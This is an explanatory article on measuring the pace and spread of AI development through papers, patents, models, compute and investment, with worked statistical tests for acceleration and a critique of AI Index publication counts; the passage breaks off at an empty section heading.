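# Measuring the pace and spread of AI development: publications, patents, models, investment and hardware as indicators

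## What is being counted, and what it stands for

Indicators of artificial intelligence (AI) development are figures used to judge how fast the technology is advancing and how widely it is spreading. Common ones are the numbers of research papers, patents and new models, the amount invested in AI companies, and the computing power of the chips sold. Governments consult them when planning laws and budgets, and forecasters use them to estimate what AI will be able to do in a few years. By recent counts, the numbers of papers and patents are growing slowly and the number of notable new models has fallen, while investment, computing capacity and the abilities of the best systems have grown fast.

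Some officials must turn such figures into advice by a fixed date. Under the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review recent developments by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and advise whether to change the legal definition of a "frontier model". The definition now covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The advice goes to the state legislature and must also cover the terms "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department therefore has to judge whether the frontier is moving faster than it did and how soon the current threshold will be out of date. Officials elsewhere who want to know how long they have to prepare have a similar task, usually without a statute that specifies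 which quantity to use.

### Why no one measures the pace directly

The pace of AI development is how far AI advances in a given time, but there is no unit for measuring that advance. Tests of what AI systems can do come closest, but the systems keep improving beyond what the tests can measure. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the test, meaning that scores were too near the top to show further progress. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track dangerous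 capabilities, but it also warns that benchmarks, the field's standard tests, often fail to capture important ones.

AI companies hold better evidence internally. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists some of the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research: how many experiments a laboratory runs, how they fail, and how much of the code AI agents write. All of this data is proprietary. Anthropic likewise argues that only direct evidence from within AI companies can show how much AI is speeding up its own development. The companies also choose which parts of this evidence to publish.

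An indicator is an observable quantity that stands for one that cannot be observed. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) uses 42 indicators, including counts of patents and job advertisements, as proxies for a country's "AI vibrancy", meaning its level of AI activity, development and impact.

Governments already collect data systematically in other fields. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) cite inflation figures, road traffic data and medical statistics from the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that governments had nothing so systematic for AI and relied on convening experts, which was too slow. They distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to detect changes. Judging pace requires monitoring, because calculating a growth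 rate takes at least two measurements and detecting a change in that rate takes at least three, all made with the same method.

### From inputs to use

Different indicators measure different stages in the development and use of AI. The first stage is inputs, which are the money, chips, data and researchers that go into AI. The second is activity that leaves a public record, such as papers, patents, and partnerships between companies or between companies and universities. This activity produces models, which are trained systems. The next stage is capability, meaning which tasks a model can do and how well it does them. The last is use, meaning how many people and organisations use the model, and for what.

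A count taken at one stage of AI development is imperfect evidence about the next. A company can double its research but publish half as much because it has started to keep its results private. A bigger model is also not necessarily better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The stages also grow at different rates. Using data up to 2024, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the computation behind leading models doubled about every five months, and private investment in AI about every 27 months.

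An indicator's position on the chain also affects how much warning it gives. A developer has to buy or rent chips before it can train a model on them, and customers can use the model only after that. Figures on inputs, such as chip purchases, therefore change early, but they are the weakest evidence of what will eventually happen in offices and hospitals. Figures on use are close to the effects people care about, but they come late.

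### Patents, models and training compute

A patent is an exclusive right to exploit an invention commercially, generally for 20 years from filing, in the country or region that grants it. In exchange, the owner must disclose how the invention works. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, most patents protect improvements to existing inventions rather than breakthroughs, and many countries generally refuse patents on mathematical methods and computer programs as such. Patent counts are therefore an imperfect measure of progress in AI, where advances consist largely of mathematical methods and programs.

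Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Many developers no longer publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a nonprofit research institute, gives a rule for the language models now in general use: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training examples, by the number of passes through the data, and by six. Where those details are missing, Epoch works from the hardware. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for instance, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. That chip can perform 125 trillion operations a second at its peak, and Epoch assumes that it ran at 30% of this:

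2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² operations × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The result is about 12,000 times below California's threshold. Estimates are much rougher for the most secretive developers. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 figure on secondhand reports, and it allows that estimates of this grade could be off by a factor of up to 31 in either direction.

Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it meets at least one of the criteria in *Inclusion*: more than 5,000 citations, a high training cost, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or comparable historical importance. Epoch's staff may also admit a model at their discretion.

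A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, though some developers attach conditions such as a ban on commercial use. Most users of other models send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. People who download a model are harder to count, because a developer can log the requests that reach its own machines but cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy.

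### Acceleration and diffusion

Pace is measured as a growth rate, the proportional change in a quantity per year, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. A quantity that doubles each year, from 100 to 200 to 400, has a constant growth rate, although many people would call this acceleration because the amount added grows each year. An official can project steady doubling forward to estimate when a quantity will reach a given level, but if the growth rate is rising, the quantity will reach that level sooner than projected.

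The largest AI companies have tied some of their safety commitments to acceleration in AI progress, which has to be judged against a baseline rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' wording. Google DeepMind's text refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but does not quantify "substantially". Anthropic's is more exact, setting the threshold at double the rate of progress it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research. Because AI does contribute, no one can observe that slower rate, and Anthropic has to estimate it. Evidence that research staff had become twice as productive would not show that the threshold had been met, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The paper recommends quantifying progress and determining a baseline trend, and suggests using an index that combines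 many benchmarks into a single score.

Diffusion is the spread of AI knowledge, models or use to more people, organisations, fields and countries. It can stop while the frontier, the best AI that exists anywhere, keeps advancing. For example, if a company trains a system better than any before it and keeps it for its own staff, the frontier advances but nothing changes for anyone outside the company. Stanford HAI classifies such models as "unreleased", meaning that only their developers or select partners can access them.

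If no one trained a better model for two years, but thousands of schools and tax offices took up an existing one as their first use of AI, use would grow while the frontier stayed where it was. Older technologies have spread in the same way. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which allows for this by scoring creation and diffusion separately. It measures the creation of technology by patents and licence income, and the diffusion of old innovations by telephones and electricity, so a country with no patents could still score well on diffusion.

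A country can lead in developing AI without leading in its use. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that the United States produces more top-tier models than China, its nearest rival, yet ranks only 24th in the share of its population that uses generative AI, far behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Officials who write rules for developers mostly need to know about the frontier, while those who plan for changes in schools or employment need figures on diffusion and will get little help from a chart of training compute.

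### Who collects the data

The Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham conceived the AI Index, the best-known collection of AI indicators, because in many discussions of AI "we are flying blind", as he said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017). AI100, a long-term Stanford study of AI, provided the seed money. The first steering committee included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who later wrote the monitoring proposal with Whittlestone. The first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), separated "volume of activity", such as conference attendance and venture capital, from "technical performance", such as how well computers understand images. Readers still confuse the two, usually by mistaking a rise in activity for a rise in ability.

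Six producers supply most of the figures in public debate:

- The AI Index, now at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), publishes a yearly report on research, models, investment, jobs, policy and public opinion.
- Epoch AI, which began in 2021, keeps databases of models, chip sales, data centres, AI companies and polls on AI use. It follows data centres through satellite images and permit records.
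- OpenAlex, run by a nonprofit, is a free catalogue of more than 477 million scholarly works, with their authors and institutions.
- PATSTAT holds records of over 125 million patent applications from more than 100 countries. The European Patent Office's *Are you new to PATSTAT?* explains what is in it.
- The OECD measures AI development and adoption through publications, research funding, patents, open-source software and investment in start-ups. Its *Trends & data overview* also leads to live charts for policymakers who cannot wait for the official statistics.
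- WIPO compiles yearly statistics from national and regional patent offices, and publishes occasional counts for AI.

These producers use one another's data. The AI Index takes its model counts from Epoch, and the OECD's live charts draw on OpenAlex for research. If the AI Index and Epoch report the same number of notable models, that doesn't confirm the number, because both are reporting Epoch's count.

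### Three questions to put to any indicator

Anyone relying on one of these figures should ask exactly what it counts, who decides what qualifies, and how late the data arrive.

Small differences in what is counted can greatly change the result. In July 2026 WIPO announced that patenting in generative AI had nearly tripled in two years, from about 14,000 patent families in 2023 to over 37,800 in 2025. A patent family is all the filings, in any country, that cover one invention, so a count of separate applications would have been higher. Generative AI made up only 8.7% of all AI-related families, so it would be wrong to quote the near-tripling as growth in AI patents overall.

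Databases also grow when they catalogue more existing works. One OpenAlex help page gives the size of the catalogue as over 240 million works, about half of what OpenAlex now reports. The additional 237 million works are not all papers written in the meantime, and the catalogue also includes books, theses and datasets. An analyst who compared the two totals would mostly be measuring OpenAlex's progress in cataloguing.

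Who decides what qualifies matters most when a count relies on judgement. Stanford HAI warns that Epoch's list of notable models is curated by hand and is not a census. The criteria have also changed. When *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used the list in April 2025, a model qualified by citations if it had more than 1,000. Epoch's documentation now requires more than 5,000, although Epoch AI's public page for the same data, *AI Models*, still gives the old figure. The cost threshold can rise even when the rules stay the same. To qualify by cost, a model must have cost over $1 million to train, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater, so each new most expensive model can raise the threshold for later ones. A fall in the number of notable models is therefore weak evidence that developers are producing less.

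The indicators also have a reporting lag, the delay between an event and its appearance in the data. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, and a model that qualifies by citations can be added only after other researchers have cited it. Patent data take longer to appear. According to WIPO, offices in many countries publish applications 18 months after filing, so the surge that WIPO reported for 2025 mostly reflects inventions that applicants filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. If an analyst in December 2026 charts applications by filing date, the chart will include few from after mid-2025, and the line will fall at the end even if the actual number of filings has not.

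Late entries also change past counts. Stanford HAI took its model counts from Epoch's database as it stood on 12 February 2026, and cautions that totals for earlier years may not match those in the previous edition, because Epoch keeps adding old models as well as new ones. Epoch has had the least time to add models from the latest year. It is therefore safer to compare the latest year's first published count with the previous year's first published count than with the previous year's current total, and the comparison holds only if the rules for inclusion were the same both times.

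## Testing whether a series is accelerating

Whether a series is accelerating can be tested in four steps:

1. Take the number added in each year (the flow), not the running total (the stock), and leave out recent years for which the data are incomplete.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each year's number. On a logarithmic scale steady exponential growth is a straight line, and acceleration is an upward bend.
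3. Calculate the growth rate, g = ln(N₂ / N₁) / years, where N₁ and N₂ are the first and last yearly numbers and "years" is the time between them. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g.
4. Test whether g has itself changed. Acceleration is the later growth rate minus the earlier one, though many analysts quote the ratio of the two instead.

For example, *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) reports 527 articles on artificial intelligence from 2008 and 2,085 from 2017 in Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. The growth rate over those nine years was ln(2,085 / 527) / 9 = 0.153 a year, which gives a doubling time of 4.5 years.

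A logarithmic rate of 0.153 equals growth of 16.5% a year, because e^0.153 = 1.165. The gap between the two figures widens as growth gets faster, and mixing them up gives wrong doubling times. A quantity that grows by 100% a year doubles in one year, but using 1.00 in the doubling-time formula instead of the logarithmic rate, 0.693, gives about eight months.

The calculation above uses only the first and last counts, so an unusual year at either end would distort it. A regression line through the logarithms of all ten counts has a slope of 0.141, which gives a doubling time of 4.9 years. Regression also gives a margin of error. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* used regression to estimate a 27-month doubling time for private AI investment, with a 95% interval of 23 to 33 months.

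Some series are already on a logarithmic scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. The paper found that a model's score on the index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the length of task it can do. Growth in this index is therefore measured in points per year, and taking logarithms again would make steady progress look like a slowdown.

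### Confusing yearly output with the running total

Ahmad and colleagues reported a doubling time of 0.45 years for 2017. At that speed the year's output would have more than quadrupled, and it actually rose by 41%. To get their growth rate they subtracted the logarithm of the year's output from the logarithm of the running total for the same year:

ln 9,734 − ln 2,085 = 9.183 − 7.643 = 1.5405, and 0.693 / 1.5405 = 0.45 years

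A growth rate has to compare the same quantity at two dates. This calculation compares a total with one of its parts, so the answer depends mostly on how many years the total covers. A field that published 1,000 articles every year for ten years would have a calculated doubling time of 0.30 years, although it had not grown. For 2017, the yearly counts give the correct growth rate of ln(2,085 / 1,475) = 0.346 and a doubling time of 2.0 years.

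| Year | Articles | Running total | Doubling time as published (years) | Doubling time from yearly counts (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 527 | 527 | – | – |
| 2009 | 600 | 1,127 | 1.10 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 606 | 1,733 | 0.66 | 70 |
| 2011 | 678 | 2,411 | 1.40 | 6.2 |
| 2012 | 763 | 3,174 | 0.49 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 834 | 4,008 | 0.44 | 7.8 |
| 2014 | 950 | 4,958 | 0.42 | 5.3 |
| 2015 | 1,216 | 6,174 | 0.43 | 2.8 |
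| 2016 | 1,475 | 7,649 | 0.42 | 3.6 |
| 2017 | 2,085 | 9,734 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

The error can also reverse the direction of a change. Output grew fastest in 2017, but the published doubling time lengthened that year because a large yearly count is closer to the running total. The odd figure for 2011 comes from a separate mistake, as the table gives the logarithm of 678 as 8.28 instead of 6.52. The same paper gives an average increase of "0.862%" a year, but this is the average of each year's output divided by the next year's, so a lower number means faster growth.

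Comparing one running total with another is legitimate, but it measures something different, the growth rate of the accumulated literature. For 2017, that rate is ln(9,734 / 7,649) = 0.241, which gives a doubling time of 2.9 years. Running totals are poor evidence of acceleration. This one more than doubled between 2008 and 2009 because the count began in 2008, and its growth rate then fell from 0.76 to 0.24 while yearly output was speeding up.

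Running totals are less of a problem when the series has a long history. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) state in *Growth rates of modern science* that they fitted running totals of publications in four databases, one of them going back to the seventeenth century. They dropped the first five years of each series as an artefact and found that the scientific literature grows by 4.1% a year, doubling in 17.3 years. Even so, a running total that old responds slowly to changes in yearly output.

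### Finding a change in the growth rate

The doubling times in the table's last column range from 2 to 70 years, so comparing one year with the next is a poor test for acceleration. A chart may be enough to show a large change. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) simply looks for changes of slope in counts of public discoveries. METR sees a sharp change for software vulnerabilities, a milder one for mathematical results and no dramatic one for optimisations.

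Segmented regression is the usual formal test. It fits two or more straight lines, joined at breakpoints, to the logarithms of the series and picks the breakpoints that minimize the squared error. A single line fitted to the AI article counts explains 93% of the variation, but this does not prove that growth was constant. The actual counts lie above the line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle, as they would if the series bent upwards. Two lines joined at 2014 remove over 90% of the squared error left by the single line. The growth rate nearly tripled, from 0.094 before 2014 (doubling in 7.4 years) to 0.262 after it (doubling in 2.6 years).

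Adding lines always improves the fit, even when the extra bends only follow noise. Analysts therefore use a measure such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter, so a lower value is better. For the AI articles, it falls from −39 with one line to −61 with two. Bornmann and colleagues applied the BIC to the whole of science. A single exponential scored 2,019, an S-shaped curve 2,206, two segments 67 and four segments −550. A fifth segment lowered the score by only 0.04. These results rule out both a constant growth rate and a single S-curve, but give almost no reason to prefer five segments to four.

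Someone who tries every possible date for a breakpoint and keeps the most striking one will find a break in almost any noisy series, so ordinary significance tests are too lenient. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the judgement of AI systems about research experiments, accounts for this when it looks for a break in one of its scores, the "compute multiplier". It tries every model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side, fits separate lines before and after, and calculates how much better they fit than a single line (the Chow F-statistic). The strongest break was at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The paper then uses a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data, to estimate the probability that chance would produce so strong a break, and finds it to be below 1 in 1,000.

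Ho and colleagues measured how often a less careful test goes wrong. They generated artificial benchmark results, some with a sudden acceleration and some without, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the breakpoint was sufficiently steeper than the slope before it. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of the series that had no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for investigation, which seems right, because an official who changed a rule after every detection would often be responding to a false alarm.

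On real benchmark data, the same method found a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. Epoch AI later estimated a 90% speed-up beginning in the same month. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but it does not independently confirm the acceleration, because both results come from the same index.

Predicting later data is a harder test of a curve than fitting existing data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each of four capability measures. It checks their predictions for the following six months, then adds one more observation and repeats the process. On three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. Several of these curves predicted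 about equally well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but could not give a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, the single straight line predicted best. That series had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, too little to detect a break reliably.

### One-off jumps and changes in the leader

Even a real break in a trend may not mean that growth will stay faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

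gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, and then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The series would then show a jump to a better level followed by a return to something like the old slope. A two-line fit to a few months of data cannot distinguish such a jump from a lasting change of pace. Later models can, because a jump happens once and a faster growth rate keeps adding to the gap.

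What the series tracks may also have changed. A chart of the best model at each date tracks whichever company is ahead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, separated the Epoch Capabilities Index by company and found that the 2024 break was a break in OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. Each company had roughly doubled its pace once. Anyone who took news of the two accelerations to mean that the frontier had doubled its pace twice would have overestimated its speed by a factor of two. A series that combines several companies, countries or databases should be tested both as a whole and separately for each one.

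### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, and many series follow an S-curve (also called a sigmoid), which rises faster and faster up to an inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling. In the commonest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

g = k (1 − y / L)

where y is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. If k is 0.40, the growth rate is still 0.38 when the series has reached 5% of its ceiling and 0.36 at 10%. It drops to 0.20 only at the halfway point. The yearly growth of the AI articles varied between 0.01 and 0.35, and nobody could pick out a fall from 0.40 to 0.38 among swings of that size.

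Better data would not necessarily reveal where a series will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Up to that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so an analyst could not distinguish them even with unlimited perfect measurements. Early data contain information about the growth rate, k, but little or none about the ceiling, L.

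Software will fit an S-curve to early data, but the estimates are biased. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates and found that the estimated inflection point stayed close to the forecast date until the actual inflection occurred. The estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level. They cite "peak oil" forecasts as a real example. Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak in world oil production, but production has kept rising. The review *Forecasting* (2020) also warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

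Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements of the length of task that 15 leading models could complete. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implied that models would never complete tasks more than twice as long as the trend had reached by that date. They wanted to show that the data were compatible with a plateau as well as with exponential growth, not to forecast a plateau, and said that data alone could not rule out either.

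Later results have not fit the predicted early plateau. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the "reasoning" training introduced then. The top score rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026, slightly faster than that trend. Growth had not slowed by the date the curve implied, although there may still be a ceiling.

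An S-curve is more useful for predicting when growth will slow if its ceiling is known from evidence outside the series. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and the share of firms that use AI cannot exceed 100%. No comparable limit is known for the number of AI papers or the length of task a model can do, so an S-curve fitted to either should not be used to predict when growth will slow.

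### Reporting lag at the end of a series

Late-arriving data can produce a false bend in a series. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) took 756 million references from publications of 1980 to 2012 and grouped them by the year of the cited work. Segmented regression divided the resulting series into four periods. The number of cited works grew by less than 1% a year until about 1750, by 2.4% until the 1920s and by 8% until about 2000. After that it fell by almost 20% a year, and by 26% a year in the medical and health sciences.

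The apparent fall after 2000 reflects the delay before works are cited, not a decline in research. The number of publications in the same database grew by about 3% a year from 1980 to 2012. Papers from 22 later years could cite a work from 1990, but a work from 2011 had hardly had time to attract citations, which in many fields are most frequent about three years after publication. A second run by Bornmann and Mutz confirms this explanation. When they used only references from papers published in 2012, the break moved from 2000 to late 2010 and the fall steepened to 73% a year. A real decline in research would have begun at about the same time whichever citing papers they used.

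The simplest of three ways to deal with the lag is to drop the most recent periods. The number to drop depends on the source. Two years would have been enough for the references from 2012 papers, but the full set needed about twelve. The drawback is that this removes the years in which an official most wants to detect a change.

Another method is to compare the first counts from successive editions, as with notable models. If each first count includes the same fraction c of the eventual total N, c cancels out, because ln(cN₂ / cN₁) = ln(N₂ / N₁). The growth rate is then correct even though both counts are too low, but it is wrong if the database has become quicker at adding records.

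The last option is to model the delay. Suppose that first editions have included about 80% of the eventual count, and the newest one has 1,200 records. The best estimate of the final figure is 1,200 / 0.8 = 1,500. If the fraction has varied between 75% and 85%, the final figure could be from about 1,410 to 1,600. If the year before had 1,400 records, growth could be anywhere from 1% to 14%, and it would be too early to say whether the series had accelerated.

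The lag may affect the AI articles too. Ahmad and colleagues say they downloaded their data on 25 January 2018. If that date is right, Web of Science had probably not finished adding articles from 2017, and the acceleration since 2014 was stronger than their counts show.

### Dividing by a total

A series can also grow because the database behind it is growing. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study of Web of Science in which the number of articles rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, but by only 17% after correction for the database's wider coverage of journals. The correction lengthened the doubling time from 19 years to 35. If a database adds works evenly across all fields, dividing the number of AI papers by the total number of papers removes this effect.

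Dividing a field's article count by the total for all fields also allows for the growth of science. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, found that the number of articles on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, doubled every six years in data up to 2018. A field whose arXiv papers doubled at the same rate therefore kept a constant share of the total. The researchers measured each field by its share of the year's articles, and they studied only fields that had peaked at least three years before the data ended, to avoid mistaking incomplete data for a decline.

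A field's share of a total grows at the field's growth rate minus the total's growth rate, because division becomes subtraction on a logarithmic scale. If a field doubles every two years (g = 0.347) on a site that doubles every six (g = 0.116), its share grows at 0.231 a year and doubles every three years.

Both rates must cover the same period. The six-year figure is an average that includes arXiv's early years, when it was small. *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (2020) counts 4,970 new articles in January 2008 and 10,332 in December 2017, so the monthly count took more than nine years to double. An analyst who used the six-year figure for that decade would subtract too much and understate how fast AI was gaining on other fields.

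Dividing by a total works less well once the field makes up much of that total. By the first half of 2020, AI papers were 20% of everything posted on arXiv, according to *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). If AI papers grow at 0.35 a year and all others at 0.05, the total grows at about 0.11, and more than half of that comes from AI. Dividing by the total therefore subtracts part of AI's growth from itself. A share's growth also has to slow as the share approaches 100%, even if the field's growth does not. Dividing by the number of *other* papers avoids both problems.

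## Counting publications

To count AI papers, an analyst has to choose a database, decide which of its papers are about AI, remove duplicates, and assign the rest to countries and sectors. Any of these choices can change the total by more than it grows in a year.

For the 2026 edition of its AI Index, Stanford HAI took the English-language papers that OpenAlex catalogues as computer science and sorted them with the CSO Classifier, a program that labels papers with topics from a list of about 15,000. The program works from titles and abstracts. It finds exact matches for topic names, uses word embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to infer related topics, then removes outliers and adds broader topics.

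The number of AI papers counted this way rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of the computer science papers in OpenAlex. The number grew by an average of 8.8% a year, a doubling time of 8.2 years. Annual growth was about 8% on average before 2023, 19.7% in 2023 and 6.3% in 2024, so the series has one exceptional year but no lasting acceleration.

Reporting lag probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) first put the 2023 total at 242,740, and the first count for 2024 was 6.2% higher, almost the same as the published growth figure. More surprisingly, AI's share of computer science fell from 41.8% to 40.9%, which implies that computer science as a whole grew faster than AI, by about 8.5%. A change in what OpenAlex covers or how it labels papers seems a more likely explanation than computer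 scientists beginning to turn away from AI in 2024.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

Searching for keywords is the simplest way to identify AI papers, but a fixed list goes out of date as researchers coin new terms. Subject tags leave the decision to authors and editors, and the result depends heavily on which tag is used. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026), an analysis of arXiv's submission records, found that the number of papers tagged "artificial intelligence" grew by 47% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, while the number tagged "machine learning" grew by 18%. Many papers carry both tags, so adding the two counts would count those papers twice.

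A classifier can find AI papers that nobody has tagged, but it reproduces the judgements in its training data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which supplied the AI Index's figures before the Index switched to OpenAlex, trained its classifier on arXiv's tags.

Topic shares can also mislead when a classifier gives one paper several topics. The AI Index puts machine learning's share at 75.7% in 2023 and 37% in 2024, but the first figure is a share of AI papers and the second is a share of all topic labels. Machine learning was a topic of 195,890 papers in 2024, or 76% of the total. The same charts show that papers on generative AI rose from about 13,000 to 34,000 in a year, an increase hidden by the slow growth of the total.

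### What a change of database did

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) used three databases that gave very different impressions of growth. In Scopus, a commercial database, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew nearly twelvefold between 2000 and 2019. In Microsoft Academic Graph, the number of AI conference papers was only 9% higher in 2019 than in 2010. On arXiv, the number of AI papers increased more than sixfold in the five years to 2020.

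Later editions each used a single combined source, but the source changed, most clearly in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*.

| Edition | Source | Latest year counted | AI papers | Growth within the edition's own series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET, English and Chinese papers | 2021 | 496,010 | – |
| 2024 | CSET, new databases and classifier | 2022 | 242,290 | 1.1% |
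| 2025 | OpenAlex, computer science only | 2023 | 242,740 | 19.7% |
| 2026 | OpenAlex, computer science only | 2024 | 257,890 | 6.3% |

The headline totals from successive editions are not comparable. Joined together, they would show AI research halving in 2022 and then standing still in 2023. The 2024 edition describes its numbers as differing "slightly" from the previous ones, but its growth rate implies about 240,000 papers for 2021, less than half the earlier figure for that year. Between the two counts, CSET dropped two large sources, Dimensions and the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure, added three others and replaced its classifier. The edition's main text still describes the count as covering English and Chinese, but its appendix says that CSET used only English papers. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

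The trend in conference papers also differs between editions of the AI Index. In the 2023 edition, the count peaked in 2019 and fell by a fifth by 2021, to 85,094. In the 2024 edition, the count for 2021 was 31,629, up 39% from the year before. Growth rates are therefore safe to quote only within one edition, and even then another database may give different figures. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, used Dimensions and found 818,642 papers in information and computer science in 2024, up 13% in a year. The AI Index's percentages imply only about 630,000 in OpenAlex.

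### Missing papers and double counting

Leaving out papers in other languages affects China most. China had 39.8% of the world's AI journal articles in 2021 in the edition that included Chinese-language papers, and 23.2% of AI papers of all types in 2023 in the English-only series. The two figures also cover different years and publication types, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the English-only series misses. The measured growth rate will also be too high if Chinese researchers are moving from Chinese to English journals, because work that would previously have gone uncounted now adds to the total.

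Papers outside computer science are missing too. Stanford HAI acknowledged that it may have undercounted AI research in fields such as the social sciences, because it ran the classifier only on computer science papers. CSET describes no such restriction, and its count for 2022 was about 40,000 higher than the OpenAlex series implies, although the two also use different classifiers. The undercount could grow if economists and chemists take up AI and publish in their own journals, because AI research would then be spreading while growth in the count slowed.

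Other papers may be counted twice, because many researchers post a preprint (a version released before peer review) and later publish the same work in a journal or at a conference. CSET compared titles and other metadata across its sources to merge such records. In the OpenAlex series for 2024, about 62,500 works come from preprint sites. If all of them also appeared as published articles, the true total would be about 195,000 instead of 258,000. The real overcount is presumably much smaller, but it could inflate growth, because preprints have made up a rising share of AI papers. The numbers for each type of venue also add up to 6,000 more than the total, so some works seem to be counted under two types. Journals account for 62.8% of the papers according to the accompanying text, but about 48% according to the chart's own figures.

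Country figures have a larger gap. In 2024, 39.3% of the AI Index's country data was "unknown", up from 20.7% in 2023, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the coverage of OpenAlex's records. China's share appeared to fall from 23.2% to 17.8%, but with the unknowns excluded it was 29.2% in both years. The United States' share appeared to fall from 9.2% to 7.3%, but with the unknowns excluded it rose from 11.6% to 12.0%. This correction assumes that papers with no known country come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which nobody has shown.

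A paper by two Americans and one Chinese author counts once for each country. Under this rule, ten countries and territories share 155 credits for the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. Fractional counting would instead give the United States two-thirds of the credit for the three-author paper and China one-third. The choice matters most for countries that collaborate often. Researchers in the United States and China wrote about 10,500 AI papers together in 2021, each of which raised both countries' totals.

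Sector figures depend on the same affiliation data. Between 2023 and 2024, the government share of AI papers rose from 4.9% to 12.4%, and the academic share fell from 84.9% to 68.1%. Institutions do not change their output that fast, so the missing affiliations are a more likely cause.

### What companies no longer publish

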